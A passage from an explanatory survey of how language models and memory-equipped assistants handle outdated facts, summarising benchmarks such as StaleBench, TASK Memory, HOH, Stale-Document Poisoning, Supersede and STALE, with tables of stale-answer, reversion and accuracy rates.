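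The clarity of a passage also affected the results. The generated passages state the facts plainly, while a Wikipedia excerpt may make them harder to find, and the small models did worst when the passage with the old fact was the clearer one. The new passage is generated for 79% of the benchmark's questions, so models would probably do worse with real documents.

Knowing about the reform may have kept five of the models from being misled by old passages, but those models are also larger or come from other providers, and any of these differences could explain their lower rates. A fair test would teach the reform to a copy of one model, then give the copy and the original the same passages.

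## Old answers when the new fact is in the prompt or a memory store

In the Vietnamese test, small models gave more old answers when the prompt contained an outdated passage as well as the current one. A model can give an old answer because it ignores the prompt and answers from its weights, or because it uses the prompt but picks the older of two versions there. Only the first error requires the weights to hold the old fact.

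### How two versions compete without a stored fact

An assistant with long-term memory saves facts as short texts, and a search program chooses which of them to put in the prompt. Suppose the store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later entry, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A user asks which team Sagan rides for now. The question names Sagan but neither team, so both sentences match it about equally well.

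*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated statement first, using 468 real changes of team, employer, office and the like. Search by embeddings, which compares texts by meaning, did so for 53% of the questions. BM25, a standard score based on shared words, did so for 59%. The language model that writes the answer takes no part in the ranking, so its weights can't be the cause of these errors.

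Putting the more recent of the top two results first raised the share of questions whose top result was current from 46% to 93%. But for 97% of the questions, the first five results still contained both the current and the outdated statement. To test whether the remaining outdated statements affected accuracy, Murshed compared two systems that returned the same first statement for each question and differed only in what came after it. Without dates in the prompt, removing the outdated statements raised one language model's accuracy by 29.5 percentage points and another's by 65.6 points.

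Sorting the whole memory store by date can put newer statements about something else ahead of the relevant fact. In *When Old Facts Return* (2026), sorting by date cut outdated answers from 36% to under 1%, but the system attempted only 72 of 130 questions. With a memory that tracked the versions of each fact, the system attempted 129 and gave no outdated answers.

The language model has a similar problem when it reads the prompt. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention has no mechanism for excluding an entry that a later one has overwritten. In a simplified attention head, suppose k older entries and one new entry match the question equally well, and the new one gets a bonus b for its position or date. Its share of the attention is

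e^b / (e^b + k)

With b = 2 and one older entry, the new entry gets 88% of the attention. If a user has mentioned living in Leeds in ten messages and moving to Bristol in one, Bristol gets 42% and Leeds 58%. A real transformer has many heads that can correct this, but in this example the old city outweighs the new one even if the model learned nothing about the user in training.

Experiments with lists of overwritten values show the same kind of competition. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a series of updates to key-value pairs and had to give each key's last value. With few updates, the errors were mostly values that came just before the last one. With more updates, the errors shifted to much older values and eventually to values that had never appeared. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models, and in every one, earlier values interfered with recall of later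 ones more than the reverse.

### Reverting to the weights

In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) count reversions to the model's weights separately from outdated answers taken from the memory store. Suppose a model learned in training that Marie Curie discovered radium, a first note in the store changes this to krypton, and a second note changes it to xenon. "Radium" is then a reversion to the weights, and "krypton" is an outdated answer from the store. Because the two wrong answers differ, the source of each mistake is fairly clear.

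The reversion rate is how often the model still gives the old answer when a note in the prompt contains the new one. It covers only questions to which the model gave the old answer when first asked without the note. The table shows the rate, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Model | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.3% (205) | 18.5% (54) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3% (231) | 43.7% (87) |
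| Qwen3-14B | 4.9% (223) | 13.8% (65) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6% (257) | 31.6% (79) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.0% (236) | 8.6% (81) |

Without the note, every rate would be 100% by construction, so even Llama stopped giving the old answer in more than half of the cases when it had the note. In five of the ten combinations of model and dataset, models adopted the note's answer 15 to 29 percentage points less often when they had given the old answer unaided. Simply overlooking some notes should not produce this gap, because a model should overlook them equally often whether or not it knew the old fact. The other five combinations showed no clear difference.

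The notes contained synthetic updates, which a model may resist more than news of a real change.

Zhao and Wu then trained two vectors per note to add to the residual stream. One makes the model follow the note when the question is about it, and the other makes the model ignore it when the question is about something else. With the vectors, reversion fell to at most 1.5% in all ten combinations. When they removed the note but kept the vectors, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to only 1.7% of CounterFact questions, about the same as with neither. The vectors therefore shift the model's preference between the prompt and the weights, as reweighting predicts, rather than supplying the answer.

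Most of this shift is shared across facts. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.811 to 0.919 with each note's own vectors, and to 0.909 with the average of all 300 notes' vectors. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines use of the note with correct answers to other questions.

### Why the old note had to go

The stale-version rate is the share of answers about revised facts that give the old value. To measure it, Zhao and Wu inserted 100 facts into a store and then revised 50 of them. With both versions left in the store and BM25 as the search method, the rate was 53% for Qwen3-8B and 14% for Llama-3.1-8B, over 150 revised facts per model. Llama did worse on reversion on CounterFact, with a rate of 46% compared with 9% for Qwen3-8B, so a model can evidently be good at following stored notes but still choose poorly between them.

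Their full method stores each fact as a note, a removable ROME-style edit and a pair of steering vectors. Leaving an old version active causes trouble in all three:

- **Notes.** The prompt can contain both values, and the model has to choose.
- **Edits.** Both versions concern the same subject, so their keys are almost identical, and one matrix can't turn the same key into two different values. A joint edit over all versions left the model giving the current value only 1.3% of the time.
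- **Vectors.** Each version's vectors push the model towards that version's answer. Adding them raised Llama's stale-version rate from 13% to 48%.

The system therefore retires all three parts of the old version when a revision arrives. To detect a revision, it finds the two most similar active notes, checks whether they concern the same subject, and prompts the model to judge whether the new note updates one of them. With notes and vectors, this lowered the stale-version rate from 55% to 10% for Qwen3-8B and from 48% to 0% for Llama. Qwen3-8B missed 14% of the true updates, which probably explains most of its remaining errors.

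Retiring old notes did not always help. For Llama without vectors, retirement removed the outdated versions but lowered accuracy on revised facts from 70% to 59%. Llama often ignores a note when it is the only one, and in this test it answered correctly on only 45% of the facts that had never changed. Automatic retirement can also delete the wrong note. In a store with several facts about each subject, Llama wrongly retired 34% of the memories.

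### One current passage and one outdated passage

*HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used real text to test how models choose between current and outdated versions of a fact. Its 96,124 questions come from comparing monthly Wikipedia snapshots from June to November 2024. Every question has a current answer, an outdated answer and passages supporting each. The tests used 10,000 of these questions. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

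The table compares two prompts, each containing the current passage and one other. The other passage is either an outdated version of the current one or a passage on a similar topic that doesn't contain the answer. A language model graded the answers, and those that were neither correct nor wrong expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, with similar passage → with outdated passage | Wrong, with similar passage → with outdated passage |
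|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% → 83.0% | 4.1% → 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% → 68.1% | 4.6% → 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% → 55.6% | 3.5% → 21.7% |

The last column may include wrong answers other than the outdated one, so it is not quite an outdated-answer rate. Part of the effect may also come from the weights. Llama 3.1's training text reportedly ends in December 2023, before these changes, so the model could have learned only the old answers from it.

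The order of the passages also affects accuracy. Qwen answered 42% of the questions correctly when the current passage came first and 70% when it came last. The larger Llama model did better with the current passage first, answering 90% correctly, compared with 75% when it came last. Each model's weights and the two passages were the same in both runs, so stored facts can't explain the difference.

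Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, made a similar comparison with single sentences. They took 74 questions from a memory benchmark, gave each model four numbered statements per question, and told it that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. When the current statement appeared with three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated one lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the outdated value.

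Many of the outdated values in this test are true in the real world. In one example, the old statement correctly credits *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, and the newer one credits it to Thomas Kyd. The models' own knowledge may have made them more likely to give the old answer, but it was not enough alone, because they always gave the newer answer when the old statement was absent.

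### When only the outdated document is in the prompt

The new fact can also be in the weights and the old one in the prompt. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 official reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They kept the questions a model answered correctly unaided, added one outdated document to the prompt, and counted how many answers became wrong.

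On medical questions, adding a document with a neutral heading and no instruction overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Instructing the models to follow the document when it conflicted with their stored knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. Of the overturned answers that the researchers categorized, nearly all gave the old recommendation and the rest were unclear.

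With a similar instruction, the rate across four open models and four fields ranged from 17% (Llama-3.1-70B on software) to 91% (the same model on medicine). GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the medical questions correctly without a document, but changed 74 of 83 correct answers when given an outdated one.

Under the same instruction, current documents corrected 97–100% of the medical answers that had been wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, they corrected 32 of 33, although the same model had reverted to its old answer in 46% of Zhao and Wu's CounterFact cases. The explicit instruction and the plausibility of real medical guidance may both have helped. So a reversion rate depends on the prompt and the type of update as well as on how strongly the weights encode the old fact.

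Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can work out from dates that a document has expired. For 50 reversals, they kept the document, the question and the two answer options fixed, and changed only the date on which the model was to answer. A perfect model would switch from the old answer to the new one in all 50 pairs. Qwen2.5-72B switched from old to new in six more pairs than it switched from new to old, a net rate of 12%. The net rate for Llama-3.1-70B was 14%. When the prompt gave the date the old guidance stopped applying, the rates rose to 94–100%.

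The two smaller models reached only 18–42% even with that help. Passage dates also made little difference to the small models in the Vietnamese test. A publication date shows how old a document is, but a model needs information about the change itself to determine whether the document is still accurate.

### Assistants that keep their own notes

Chat assistants also have to track changes in their users' lives. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used 78 questions about such changes, such as where a friend of the user had moved. In one condition, the model read the relevant conversations in full. In the other, it read them one at a time, rewrote its notes after each one, keeping them to at most 300 characters, and answered from the notes alone.

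| Model | Full conversations | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| gpt-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| gpt-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Even the best model only narrowed the gap. Patel then tested whether the notes were too short, using gpt-4.1-mini and 25 of the questions. Lengthening the history from about two conversations to 48 lowered accuracy from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit on note length to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%, because the model corrected four wrong answers but got four others wrong that it had previously answered correctly. A test of 25 questions could miss a moderate benefit from longer notes, and the extra conversations added unrelated material rather than further updates.

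Training helped somewhat. Patel used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 invented histories, rewarding answers that gave the current value. Its accuracy on the 78 real questions rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, or from seven correct answers to 13, but this result comes from a single training run.

These scores don't measure how often the models gave outdated answers. In many of the errors, the model said the user had never mentioned the subject, because the notes no longer contained it. This is also absence, but from the notes instead of the weights. The training runs didn't penalise outdated answers either, although the software can.

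The problem also affects widely used products. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system for ChatGPT, lists staleness among the problems the company had observed. According to Patel, the success rate on OpenAI's own test of updating outdated context rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1%.

Users often don't announce that a fact has changed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later message only implies it. A user who cycles to work might later mention a broken leg, for example. The researchers buried the two messages in histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three kinds of question:

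- **Recognition:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** since I ride every day, can you plan my bike maintenance?
- **Action:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The first three columns below cover the easier half of the scenarios, where both messages are about the same attribute, such as where the user lives. The overall score also includes the harder half, where a change in one attribute affects another, as with the broken leg. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% overall without them.

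| System | Recognition | False premise | Action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91% | 78% | 32% | 68.0% |

Gemini recognised far more changes than it acted on. The recognition question is easier because the word "still" hints that something may have changed. The false-premise question repeats the old fact, so a wrong reply may partly reflect a tendency to agree with the user.

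Failed searches explain only some of the errors. LightMem retrieved the newer message for 78% of the recognition questions but still answered 56% of those questions incorrectly. When it saved new messages, it often found the related old entries but marked only 3.3% of them as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to check, when a message arrives, whether each related memory is still valid, and to block outdated memories from being used as current facts. This greatly improved its handling of false premises, but it acted on the change in only 32% of the easier scenarios. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) later measured a lower overall score of 51.7% for CUPMem and a score of 52.0% for a new system, StateGraph.

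### What an answer from the prompt reveals about the weights

Text in a prompt does not change the model's weights, so none of these experiments can show whether updating the weights replaces an old fact. Supersede and STALE are even less informative about stored facts because their questions are about individual users' circumstances, which are very unlikely to have been in the training data.

The experiments show examples of reweighting when the old fact is known to remain. In TASK Memory, a note alone often changed the answer, and vectors that contained no answer made the note far more effective.

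Ahmed and colleagues' results also weaken one kind of evidence from edited models. In their test, the outdated document hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's margin in the first half of the layers but lowered it by 1.4 on average in the second half. Nobody had edited Qwen, and it answered correctly without the document, so the old answers that Xie and colleagues saw in the later layers of edited models may also have come from the prompt.

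An experimenter could use two tests to separate the effect of the model's weights from that of outdated text in the prompt or memory store. In the first, both versions of a fact would be invented, so the weights would favour neither. In the second, the older version would be a real fact, and any additional old answers would be due to the weights. TASK Memory's revision test comes close to the first test because its outdated values came from earlier notes. Qwen3-8B still gave those values in 53% of its answers.
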